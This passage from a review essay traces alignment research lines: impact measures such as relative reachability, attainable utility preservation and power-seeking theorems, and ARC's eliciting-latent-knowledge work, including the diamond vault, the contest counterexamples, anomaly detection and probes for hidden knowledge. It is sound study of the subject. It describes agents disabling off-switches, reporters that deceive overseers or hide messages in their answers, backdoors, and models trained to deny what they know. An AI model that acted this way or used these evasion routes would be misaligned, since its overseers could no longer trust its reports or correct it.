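Other papers rely less on MIRI's work. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Löbian obstacle as a limit on any self-improving system, so it requires only approximate trust in a successor, over a bounded period. Its proofs do not use the obstacle as a lemma. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) discusses the obstacle and tiling agents as related work, but the self-reference in its own constructions comes from Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result from 1952 or earlier that is independent of MIRI's work.

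Defenders of agent foundations go further, saying that many of the team's ideas have become basic to how people discuss agency throughout AI. They have a good case on vocabulary, since corrigibility, inner alignment and embedded agency are now ordinary terms in the field. A shared word is weaker evidence than a shared theorem, because an author can write about corrigible systems without using anything the 2015 paper established. But MIRI's stated aim was to remove confusion, and for such work a widely adopted distinction is a result if later arguments would fail without it. Demski's treatment of corrigibility as trust does depend on the distinction in this way, though many passing uses of the word probably don't.

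The line is vulnerable because few people know it well. In his call for collaborators, Demski wrote that he knew of no other past contributor to tiling who still worked on it, and that many results and ideas remained unpublished. His remedy was a part-time project, ten hours a week for about three and a half months, to teach newcomers enough to make progress, and he was not being paid for it.

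## Impact measures: a line that built on itself and then faded

Agent foundations lost its home institution, but a few researchers who still need its theorems continue to work on it. Research on impact measures was always spread more widely. Between 2017 and 2020, a few people at several institutions corrected one another's formulas, and by 2022 one of the main contributors had stopped working on the subject. Their papers are a test of whether a line of research can build on itself and still contribute little to the rest of the field.

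### One penalty in place of a list

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) gave the usual statement of the side-effects problem. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli quote its central point in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). An objective that covers only one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to everything else, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. The designer of a box-carrying robot could forbid it to break the vase in its path, but would also need rules for the lamp and the cat. An impact measure replaces these separate rules with one general penalty for changing the environment.

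Stuart Armstrong and Ben Levinstein made an early proposal of this kind in 2017. They penalised an AI for changing features of the world, compared with a world in which nobody had ever turned it on. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put such penalties into a common form. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

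Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the actual state s deviates from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A suitable β stops a robot from knocking over a vase to save a second. It still lets the robot break eggs for an omelette, because the reward is high and there is no other way to make one. Most of the later work went into choosing d and s′.

Older methods for safe exploration asked whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. Breaking one vase already makes that impossible, so breaking a hundred costs no more. Krakovna and her colleagues wanted a measure that registers the size of the damage. They defined the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ =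 1, this is simply the best available chance of ever getting there. Relative reachability is then

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0),

the average loss of reachability over all states S. A robot that shoves a box into a corner puts every arrangement with the box elsewhere out of reach, so it pays more than one that pushes the box aside.

### Three baselines and a vase

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, which works as long as nothing but the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and her colleagues used a simulated sushi restaurant to show what happens otherwise. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and once he eats it, the starting state can't be restored. An agent with this baseline therefore has a reason to take the dish off the belt before it reaches him. The researchers call this problem interference.

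The inaction baseline fixes this by comparing the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent is not penalized for letting him. But this baseline has its own fault, called offsetting, as a simplified version of another of their test worlds shows.

A belt carries a vase towards a drop, and a robot gets a reward of 50 for lifting the vase off the belt. Only three states matter: the vase is on the belt, safe on the floor, or broken. The robot can reach all three states from either of the first two, but a broken vase stays broken. Let γ = 1 and β = 3, and let the penalty count gains in reachability as well as losses. Suppose that the vase would have broken at the moment of the rescue without the robot, and that 15 steps remain.

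With the inaction baseline, two more states are reachable when the vase is intact than when it is broken, so d = 2/3 and the robot receives a penalty of 3 × 2/3 = 2 at every step. If it leaves the vase on the floor, it ends with 50 − 15 × 2 = 20. If it puts the vase back and lets it break three steps later, it ends with 50 − 3 × 2 = 44. It therefore destroys the vase after earning the reward for saving it. The Future of Life Institute explains that such a penalty is as large when an agent prevents a breakage as when it causes one.

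The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that step, projecting what would follow from each. Lifting the vase incurs a single penalty of 2, because the vase would otherwise have broken. Waiting incurs no penalty, which leaves 48. Putting the vase back would incur another penalty of 2, so the robot doesn't do it.

This baseline has weaknesses too, and Krakovna and her colleagues named one. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that some offsetting is desirable. An agent should not undo the purpose of its task, but it should undo what it did merely as a means, such as opening a door on the way. The stepwise baseline gives it no incentive to shut the door.

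### Attainable utility preservation

Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, changed what the penalty measures. On his website, TurnTrout, he recalls that existing work treated impact as a change in the state of the world. He came to think of it as a change in an agent's ability to get what it wants. A bomb that destroys buildings matters because it ruins people's lives, while the same bomb in an empty desert would have little impact.

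His measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides the one for its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward of kind i that the agent could collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where Scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) and λ sets the weight. The auxiliary rewards can be random. Damage to expensive factory equipment hinders a great many goals, and the goal that the designer should have specified is probably among them, even if nobody knows what it is.

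The penalty uses absolute values because of a concern about shutdown. If the agent expects someone to switch it off, disabling the switch increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. Turner and his co-authors cite the 2015 paper on corrigibility for the requirement that an agent accept shutdown without seeking it, so this work on impact measures drew on corrigibility research.

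The formula can also penalize an action too little when the agent could take the same action later. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is running, and the agent can disable its off-switch either now or one step later. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting a step is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1, although the real difference between continuing to run and being off is 250. Turner and his colleagues fixed this by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice before comparing the results.

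Few stretches of alignment research meet the test of dependence as plainly as the work of these two groups. Turner's team based the analysis of design choices in its 2019 paper on the 2018 paper's division of a penalty into baseline and deviation, and showed that relative reachability is a special case of its own measure. Krakovna's team then revised the 2018 paper, adopting Turner's stepwise baseline, using his off-switch test and comparing attainable utility with relative reachability. They also object that his simulation compares the two branches at a single later moment and misses whatever happens afterwards, and they supply a recursive formula that covers all later steps. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues proposed another penalty, based on the agent's ability to carry out future tasks. She discusses it alongside relative reachability in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety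 research.

### What the experiments showed

Both groups tested their measures in gridworlds, small simulated rooms where an agent moves from square to square. Krakovna's team trained simple learning agents for 10,000 episodes, with 20 random seeds for each combination of baseline and measure. They scored behaviour from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (best). In the box world, an agent without a penalty scored 0. Relative reachability and attainable utility raised the score close to 1 with every baseline, while the older return-to-baseline measure left it at 0.

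The other worlds are less useful for measuring the benefits of a penalty, because an agent without one already scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. These tests show the harm a badly designed penalty can do. For example, both newer measures scored 0 in the sushi world when they used the starting state as the baseline.

Turner's team used five gridworlds. In Options the agent should not push a crate into a corner, in Damage it should not bump into a person, in Correction it should not disable its off-switch, and in Interference it should not stop a moving pallet. Offset repeats the task with the vase on the belt. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

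| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning with a model | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, learning without a model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
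| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Each changed component fails where the theory predicts. Turner and his colleagues expected relative reachability, the older measure, to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and absolute value as AUP. They claimed that AUP scales better, not that its basic idea was an improvement. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, whereas AUP only has to learn the values of the auxiliary rewards. The standard set contained 30 random rewards, but five were enough.

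Krakovna's experiments are weaker evidence for practical use because of how the team chose β. They tried eight values, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a measure that reflected the designer's true preferences. A designer who could compute that measure would have little need for an impact penalty. Setting λ raises the same difficulty. In Turner's gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and any chance of auxiliary reward, so the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. That is 0.33 at the default λ = 0.67, and if λ is above 1 the agent never finishes.

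In 2020, Turner's team gave AUP a harder test in SafeLife, a set of large, chaotic worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours. The team rewarded an agent for destroying red dots and finishing the level. The levels also contained fragile green patterns, which the reward did not mention. The agent trained with AUP left the green patterns alone and still destroyed the red dots. It preserved its ability to pursue a single auxiliary reward, which the team had obtained by unsupervised learning, so nobody had to label what was worth protecting. SafeLife is still a game, but the result shows that the method can work in environments larger than a room of a few squares.

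### Why the work declined

No failed experiment ended this line of research. At the end of his doctorate in 2022, Turner wrote in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* that AUP is "pointless for AGI alignment" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work). He thought he should have given up impact measures much earlier, and that he had stayed because it felt good to prove theorems about clearly defined problems. He also noticed that after becoming excited about a new theory of how values form, he lost hope in several older approaches at once, though the new theory gave him no specific objection to any of them. Another researcher, who had also moved on, commented on the post that impact measures were of little use for alignment, apart from removing confusion.

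In 2019, Turner asked for objections in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who had written when explaining a grant to Turner that such work was very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. According to *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, a method would need to provide guarantees before its first action, cope with uncertain and partly hidden surroundings, and permit the large effects that some useful tasks require before anyone used it in the real world. The gridworld agents with the best results had perfect models of their worlds, so they were far from meeting the first two requirements.

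Turner himself saw a problem that better mathematics would not solve, because the penalty restrains only agents whose builders choose to use it. A careful designer can start with a heavy penalty and lighten it until the agent does something useful. But if many people can build powerful AI and nobody can align it, he wrote in a post on TurnTrout, the first person to set the measure too loosely or to discard it "ends the game".

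In July 2022 he added a more basic criticism. In a list of his own mistakes on TurnTrout, he writes that he had spent thousands of hours on theorems about reinforcement learning agents before he realised that trained systems need not try to maximise their reward. He explains in a note now attached to his first post on AUP that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it and need not become the system's goal. If so, subtracting a penalty from the reward does not guarantee that a trained network will care about its impact. The criticism does not apply to the gridworld planners, because their designers programmed them to maximise the penalised reward. The penalty may still make trained networks more cautious in practice, as it did in SafeLife.

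In October 2024, Turner wrote on his website that he had expected AGI to take longer and to come through robots and simulated games, but that AI had instead learned language and general concepts. He found it hard to imagine that a robot driven by a language model would know its owner wanted a clean room and still smash the vases to finish sooner, though it might break them by accident if it misjudged its own actions. A field that stops work for this reason still has its results, but it no longer expects the kind of agent it designed them for. Turner thought AUP might still one day be useful in agents built on language models.

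### From impact to power

The most influential offshoot appeared before the decline. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post on DeepMind's safety research blog, summarises the two measures, and its forum page includes the hope that these measures might support a formal theory of how optimisation affects the world. Turner wrote a series of posts on impact and describes it as being about why some things seem like big deals to us and whether most agents best achieve their goals by seeking power.

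To answer that question he needed a definition of power, and he built it from the same material as AUP. For rewards R drawn from a distribution D,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V*_R(s, γ) is the most discounted reward that an agent starting in s can collect. The definition leaves out R(s), which the agent receives whatever it does next, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of reward per step. Power is thus the average ability to achieve a goal drawn at random. AUP penalises changes in that ability for a sample of goals, and since a change in an average can't exceed the average size of the changes, an agent with a small penalty has also gained or lost little power over the sampled goals.

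Suppose an agent can move to any of n states and must stay in the one it picks, and that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent's power is the expected value of the largest of these n numbers, which is n/(n + 1). With a single option, such as shutdown, it is 1/2, and with three it is 3/4. If the agent must first choose between a door leading to one final state and a door leading to three, the best of the four states is behind the second door three times out of four. For most reward functions, then, the optimal choice is the door that keeps more options open.

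"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", a 2021 conference paper, proves a general result of this sort for environments with certain symmetries, which are present in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed. A 2022 follow-up extended the result from optimal policies to a wider class of decision-makers. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also contains the AUP paper, so AUP became a possible remedy within a larger study of power-seeking.

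The theorems inherited a definition of what matters, the ability to achieve many different goals. They drew less on earlier work than Turner's and Krakovna's teams did when they borrowed each other's formulas, because the argument about the doors doesn't depend on the gridworld results or the choice of baseline. The theorems also inherited the assumption about reward. Turner wrote in 2024 that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop misleading people into treating optimal policies as a guide to trained systems. The theorems remain true of optimal policies. In the discussion of his 2022 post, the researcher who had also given up impact measures defended the theorems on practical grounds, since a formal paper had been the best way to explain the danger of power-seeking to colleagues at DeepMind.

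Some readers valued the original work for more than its formulas. One reviewer of *Towards a new impact measure*, Turner's first post on AUP, judged it negatively overall but wrote that Turner had taken the approach much further than seemed possible, and that this had clarified a significant part of the alignment problem. This kind of clarification is hard to trace in later papers.

### Side effects of language-model agents

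Language models now send email, edit files and buy things, and research on their side effects has revived. Most of it uses a different definition. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts an action as collateral damage if the user did not authorise it, such as writing to the wrong object or contacting an unintended recipient. The study gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and automatically compared their recorded actions with what the user had allowed. Damage occurred in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs. The rate was 38.8 per cent when the trap was an ambiguous task, and averaged 8.4 per cent for the other traps.

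An older impact measure based on reachability would do badly on these tasks, because a message to the wrong colleague barely changes which states an agent can reach, while deleting ten thousand files at the owner's request changes a lot. The agents of 2018 received no instructions, so their designers had to define impact without considering what anyone had permitted. The new benchmark therefore loses little by omitting reachability.

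In October 2024 Turner wondered whether one could simply ask a language-model agent to check before doing anything drastic. The high rate of damage in ambiguous tasks suggests that agents often do not check. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports the same problem in training, where no version of its agents learned to ask which contact the user meant.

Other recent papers are closer to the old problem. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) observes that nobody can list in advance every way a task may go wrong, which was the original argument for a general penalty. Its remedy is a separate check of the whole record after the agent has acted. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists harmful behaviours, from altered firewall rules to unintended purchases, in order to provoke and study them. *ClashBench* (2026) tests whether agents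 succeed by interfering with other useful work on the same machine. It cites Turner's and Krakovna's 2020 papers, but only as related work, which does not show that it depends on them.

*POLAR* (2026) comes close to reachability with a different method, which scores a tool call by whether a later call can undo it. A call with an exact inverse keeps its full weight w, one that the agent can only compensate for keeps w · (1 − loss), and one that uses something up irreversibly scores 0. If w is 1 and cancelling an order loses a fifth of its value, the score is 0.8. Every irreversible call scores 0 regardless of size, a problem that relative reachability was meant to fix, although *POLAR* also keeps a running total of losses over a series of calls.

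A smaller group of papers builds directly on the older work, so the line is not strictly abandoned. In 2022, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith extended the problem to epistemic side effects, which are unintended changes to what other agents know or believe. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an extension of AUP as one of five separate objectives, ranked in a fixed order so that no amount of task reward can outweigh a violation of a higher-priority objective.

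*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, which may be smaller models. It also addresses the old difficulty of choosing the penalty's weight, λ, by adjusting it after each action. The change is η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the observed harm between 0 and 1, α is the tolerated average, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05, one fully harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it, which holds the long-run average harm to 0.05. Unlike Turner's method, this one needs somebody to recognise harm after it has happened. On a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers used it to restrain a stronger agent that was working against them.

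## Eliciting latent knowledge: whether failed proposals count as progress

Research on impact measures produced formulas that other people could reuse. ELK research has produced few methods that anyone would trust with a powerful system, but many proposals, each with a reason why it would fail. Whether these proposals count as usable results depends on what later researchers can learn from their failures.

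A failure is informative when people know its cause, when that cause also applies to proposals nobody has made yet, and when anyone can check whether a new proposal avoids it. It becomes part of cumulative progress once later researchers use that information. For example, if a chemist records only that a catalyst produced no reaction, a colleague can rule out one substance. If the chemist also finds that sulphur in the raw material ruined the catalyst, and that sulphur ruins any catalyst made of the same metal, the colleague can rule out a whole class of catalysts and knows to remove the sulphur before trying again.

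### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the problem, describes a hypothetical building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. An AI system searches over sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted result. Its core is a predictor, a network trained to predict what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People watch the predicted footage and judge whether it looks good.

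Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge them only by the footage. They therefore approve a plan that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal, or a screen in front of the camera, as readily as one that keeps the diamond safe. Yet the predictor must in some sense represent the theft to predict the footage correctly. Christiano and his co-authors want to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

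The obvious way to get an honest reporter is to train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers hard questions honestly. But at least two different reporters would do equally well in this training because they agree on every easy case. The direct translator finds what represents the diamond in the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. The human simulator reports what a person watching the predicted footage would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and hides the theft with a perfect screen, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If the people labeling the training data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

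To make this precise, the report assumes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables with arrows showing which depends on which. The human net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space. A direct translator would search those points for the diamond and set the human variable to match. A human simulator would copy only the footage and the actions, and infer the rest as a person would.

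### Proposals and counterexamples

ARC approached the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a way the predictor and the people might reason, and then a bad reporter that the strategy could produce in that situation. The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows better. If the builder cannot show that this is implausible, the strategy fails. One possible case is enough, even an unlikely one, because ARC wanted a method that works no matter what training does to the inside of a model.

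One strategy was to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people watching the footage, and then supply the correct labels. Suppose a person could think of 100 software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives a wrong answer in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter makes no avoidable mistakes in training, but it misses an attack that relies on physics no human understands. Better-informed humans do not solve the problem either. Even if AI assistants trained by methods such as debate worked perfectly, training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than any science people can follow.

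Christiano and his colleagues therefore turned to penalties on the reporter itself. Training would minimise the reporter's error plus a penalty, and since both reporters make the same errors, it would select the one with the lower penalty. Penalising complexity can favour the translator when the predictor is small enough, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only needs to locate certain concepts. But the translator can grow with the predictor, while the human simulator stays the same size. Suppose the simulator takes 50 million parameters and the translator takes one for every thousand variables in the predictor's net. The translator needs only 10 million parameters when the net has 10 billion variables, but it needs 100 million when the net has 100 billion, so the penalty then favours the simulator.

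A subtler penalty would depend on how much computation the predictor does to produce everything a reporter reads. The predictor computes the footage last, so a reporter that needs the footage should be penalised more than a direct translator, which can read the variables for the diamond earlier. This fails if a robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond for ever, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain what people will believe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops as soon as it can settle either of these questions therefore finishes before the direct translator.

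A further strategy was to penalise reporters that would work with many different predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor, while a human simulator reads only the footage and could be attached to almost any predictor. The penalty might be the logarithm of the number of predictors with which the reporter gives sensible answers. A bad reporter can escape it by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense otherwise. This check is simple if the predictor has a short description. The predictor must also be enormous, or the earlier penalty on complexity would already have favoured the translator. A low-level model of physics meets both conditions, since a few laws govern a huge number of atoms. The breaker therefore also had to build on earlier rounds, by finding one case that defeats both the new strategy and the old ones.

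Some of the counterexamples are weaker than others. Christiano and colleagues were much more hopeful about penalising computation time than about their other strategies, because a cleverly chosen set of questions might make simulating humans slower than translating. They also said that their argument against checking the reporter's answers for consistency was far from watertight. They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution is possible and a 25 per cent chance that major progress would change their picture within a year.

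### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to take the builder's role and submit proposals. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry had to handle every counterexample on a public list to win more than an honourable mention. Entries that did so earned $5,000, and a proposal that was new to ARC and either very promising or hard to break could earn $50,000. ARC also paid four people a total of $11,000 for earlier proposals and added the counterexamples to those proposals to the list. It could add more counterexamples during the contest, and later entries had to handle those too.

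According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the first round brought 30 proposals from 25 people, and eight people shared $70,000. By the end of the contest, according to *ELK prize results*, ARC had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. About one proposal in six won a prize, and nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC grouped most of the proposals by the counterexample that ruled them out.

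| Strategy | What stopped it | Highest award for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The reporter varies its answers at random | Honourable mention |
| Penalise reporters that help to predict human behaviour | The reporter scrambles its simulation of a human | Honourable mention |
| Reward answers that another AI finds useful | The reporter hides messages in its answers | Prize |
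| Penalise abrupt changes in the answers | The predictor's own representation changes abruptly | Prize |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The best compression itself simulates a human | Prize |

In the third family, proposals responded to earlier counterexamples. Because a reporter can vary its answers at random, these proposals try to make the variation carry information that helps another AI, for instance to guess the predictor's internal state. But the reporter can then hide information in its choice of words. Some entrants blocked this by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other. Alignment Research Center staff could find a counterexample to this version only by assuming that the reporter hides its message in facts the footage doesn't determine, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. They considered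 this a substantive additional assumption and gave prizes to the proposals that forced them to make it.

In the discussion of *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one prizewinner estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. Few researchers have measured their dependence on someone else's work so directly. The prizewinner asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of the money, using the Shapley value, which averages each person's contribution over every order in which they might have joined. Viteri's comment contributes nothing if it comes first, because it produces no proposal by itself, and half of the result if it comes second, so the average is a quarter.

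The contest also produced much duplication. ARC had already considered most of the submitted approaches, and it wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. In the discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted two rough ideas that ARC thought existing counterexamples covered. In such cases the list of counterexamples works as intended and saves everyone a longer evaluation. But entrants could not use ideas that ARC had considered but not yet published, so some had to rediscover them.

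### ARC's turn to explanations

After the contest, ARC moved towards mathematics. It published *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), about an open problem that it then called central to its approach to ELK. Mathematicians often make good guesses without a proof by treating two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason not to. If each of two conditions holds for half of all inputs, one guesses that both hold for a quarter. If someone then points out that the conditions are opposites, the estimate drops to zero. A heuristic estimator would do this systematically, revising its estimate as it receives arguments. The paper poses the problem of finding better estimators of how often a logical circuit outputs 1, and explains why one of its own estimators for arithmetic circuits is inadequate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* takes up the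 same question, so work within this line has been cumulative.

Mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to connect these estimators with the vault. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* presents it as a follow-up to the 2021 report and uses the same example of a diamond watched by cameras. On ordinary days, the predictor predicts footage of a diamond because it represents a diamond in the room. Given an explanation of that connection, one could raise an alarm whenever it predicts the same footage for another reason, without training an honest reporter. The 2021 report had already suggested examining why each kind of reporter gives consistent answers.

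David Matolcsi worked on this agenda at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of it. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* he asks which facts an explanation may simply assume. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama", and there is no deeper reason to discover. But if an explanation may assume that fact, it might also assume that "the model behaves well when asked", which could let a deceptive model go undetected. His follow-up post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, discusses the obstacles to detection itself. He also worries about a vault system that hires people or builds another AI. An explanation would then have to refer to these helpers' goals, which don't reveal whether they use legitimate means.

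Someone who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system and to assume facts only about the outside data. For example, researchers should be able to calculate how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, rather than accept the queen's value as given. This change removes much of the ambiguity in Matolcsi's first objection but makes the task harder.

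Work on anomaly detection itself has made little progress. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, researcher Mike Winer lists it as optional and says it is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he cannot explain how it would work. ARC now works mainly on the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that for any type of network, some method of calculation from the network's inner workings estimates its average behaviour at least as well as running it on random inputs.

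Winer illustrates such a method with prime factors. Each whole number gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value up to 2³⁰, about a billion. If 1,000 numbers are checked and 520 have the value +1 and 480 have −1, the total is 40. Ordinary sampling then estimates the average as 40/1,000 = 0.04. The mechanistic method presumes that the unchecked values cancel out, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. Unlike sampling, it doesn't rely on unchecked cases resembling checked ones. That assumption fails for a human simulator, which answers perfectly wherever people can check it.

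The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an algorithm that beats sampling on average for simple networks with random weights, and it has started a public contest to improve on its algorithms for these networks. Trained networks are harder because they contain structure that has to be identified for the estimator, and Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. Christiano returned as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he gives the agenda about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If it fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that this will be clear within six to twelve months. Shallow Review's entry *Heuristic explanations* estimates that between one and ten people work on the agenda full time.

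This successor keeps the 2021 report's problem and its requirement that a method work in the worst case. It relies less on the individual counterexamples, because a theorem about random networks doesn't need the rigged camera or the oversized Bayes net. But one counterexample reappears from 2022, when ARC rejected a family of contest entries because a reporter could scramble its simulation of a human beyond recognition. Winer writes that if a network's weights could be scrambled in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to record structure while training creates it. This is one of the main features of the current plan, although Winer presents the point about scrambling as a belief common among cryptographers rather than a lesson of the contest.

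### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Other researchers looked for knowledge in real language models. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, contrast-consistent search, in 2022. They give a model a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and train a probe, a simple function that reads the model's internal activations and returns a probability p for each. Nobody tells the probe which statement is true. It only has to minimise

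[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small when the probabilities of the statement and its negation add up to one, and the second penalizes the probe for assigning 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Truth has the required pattern, but so does anything else that flips between a statement and its negation. If the text mentions Alice's opinion, a probe that returns 1 for statements Alice would accept and 0 for their negations has zero loss, whether or not she is right. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this objection in 2023, and in their experiments the probe often picked up a planted feature of this sort instead of the truth. The 2021 report had made a similar argument against checking a reporter for consistency, since different stories can all be consistent. One of Farquhar's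 co-authors, Vikrant Varma, had won a prize in ARC's contest with Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar. People who knew the earlier argument were therefore clearly working on the later one, although this does not prove that the objection came from the contest.

Two further projects from 2023 built test cases. Researchers at Redwood Research published benchmarks for measurement tampering, where a model predicts several measurements of an outcome and a detector must tell whether the outcome occurred or someone interfered with the measurements. This is a version of the vault problem that can be scored. The other project, EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, used 12 datasets to train models that make systematic errors only when the word "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually found the right answer even when the model's output was wrong.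 EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* credits Christiano and ARC with identifying the problem.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, combined these models with ARC's other idea. Their detectors compare a model's internal features in a test environment with those in training, and flag differences. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had better results with backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. On image models, across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, their method reached an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best. They object to methods that analyse internal representations because a model can obfuscate these. The same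 difficulty stopped a family of contest entries. A backdoor trigger is a sharper anomaly than a subtle change in a predictor's reasons, so good results on backdoors are only limited evidence that the vault would be safe.

In a newer group of experiments, researchers train a model to keep a secret and then try to extract it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a word without ever stating it. Both ordinary questioning and methods that read the model's internal state recovered the word. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), published later that year, describes three families of models trained to use a piece of knowledge and deny having it. One model, for instance, writes replies that fit a female user but denies knowing the user's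 gender. Another language model then acts as an auditor and tries to guess the secret. The most effective techniques supply the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue, without reading its internal state.

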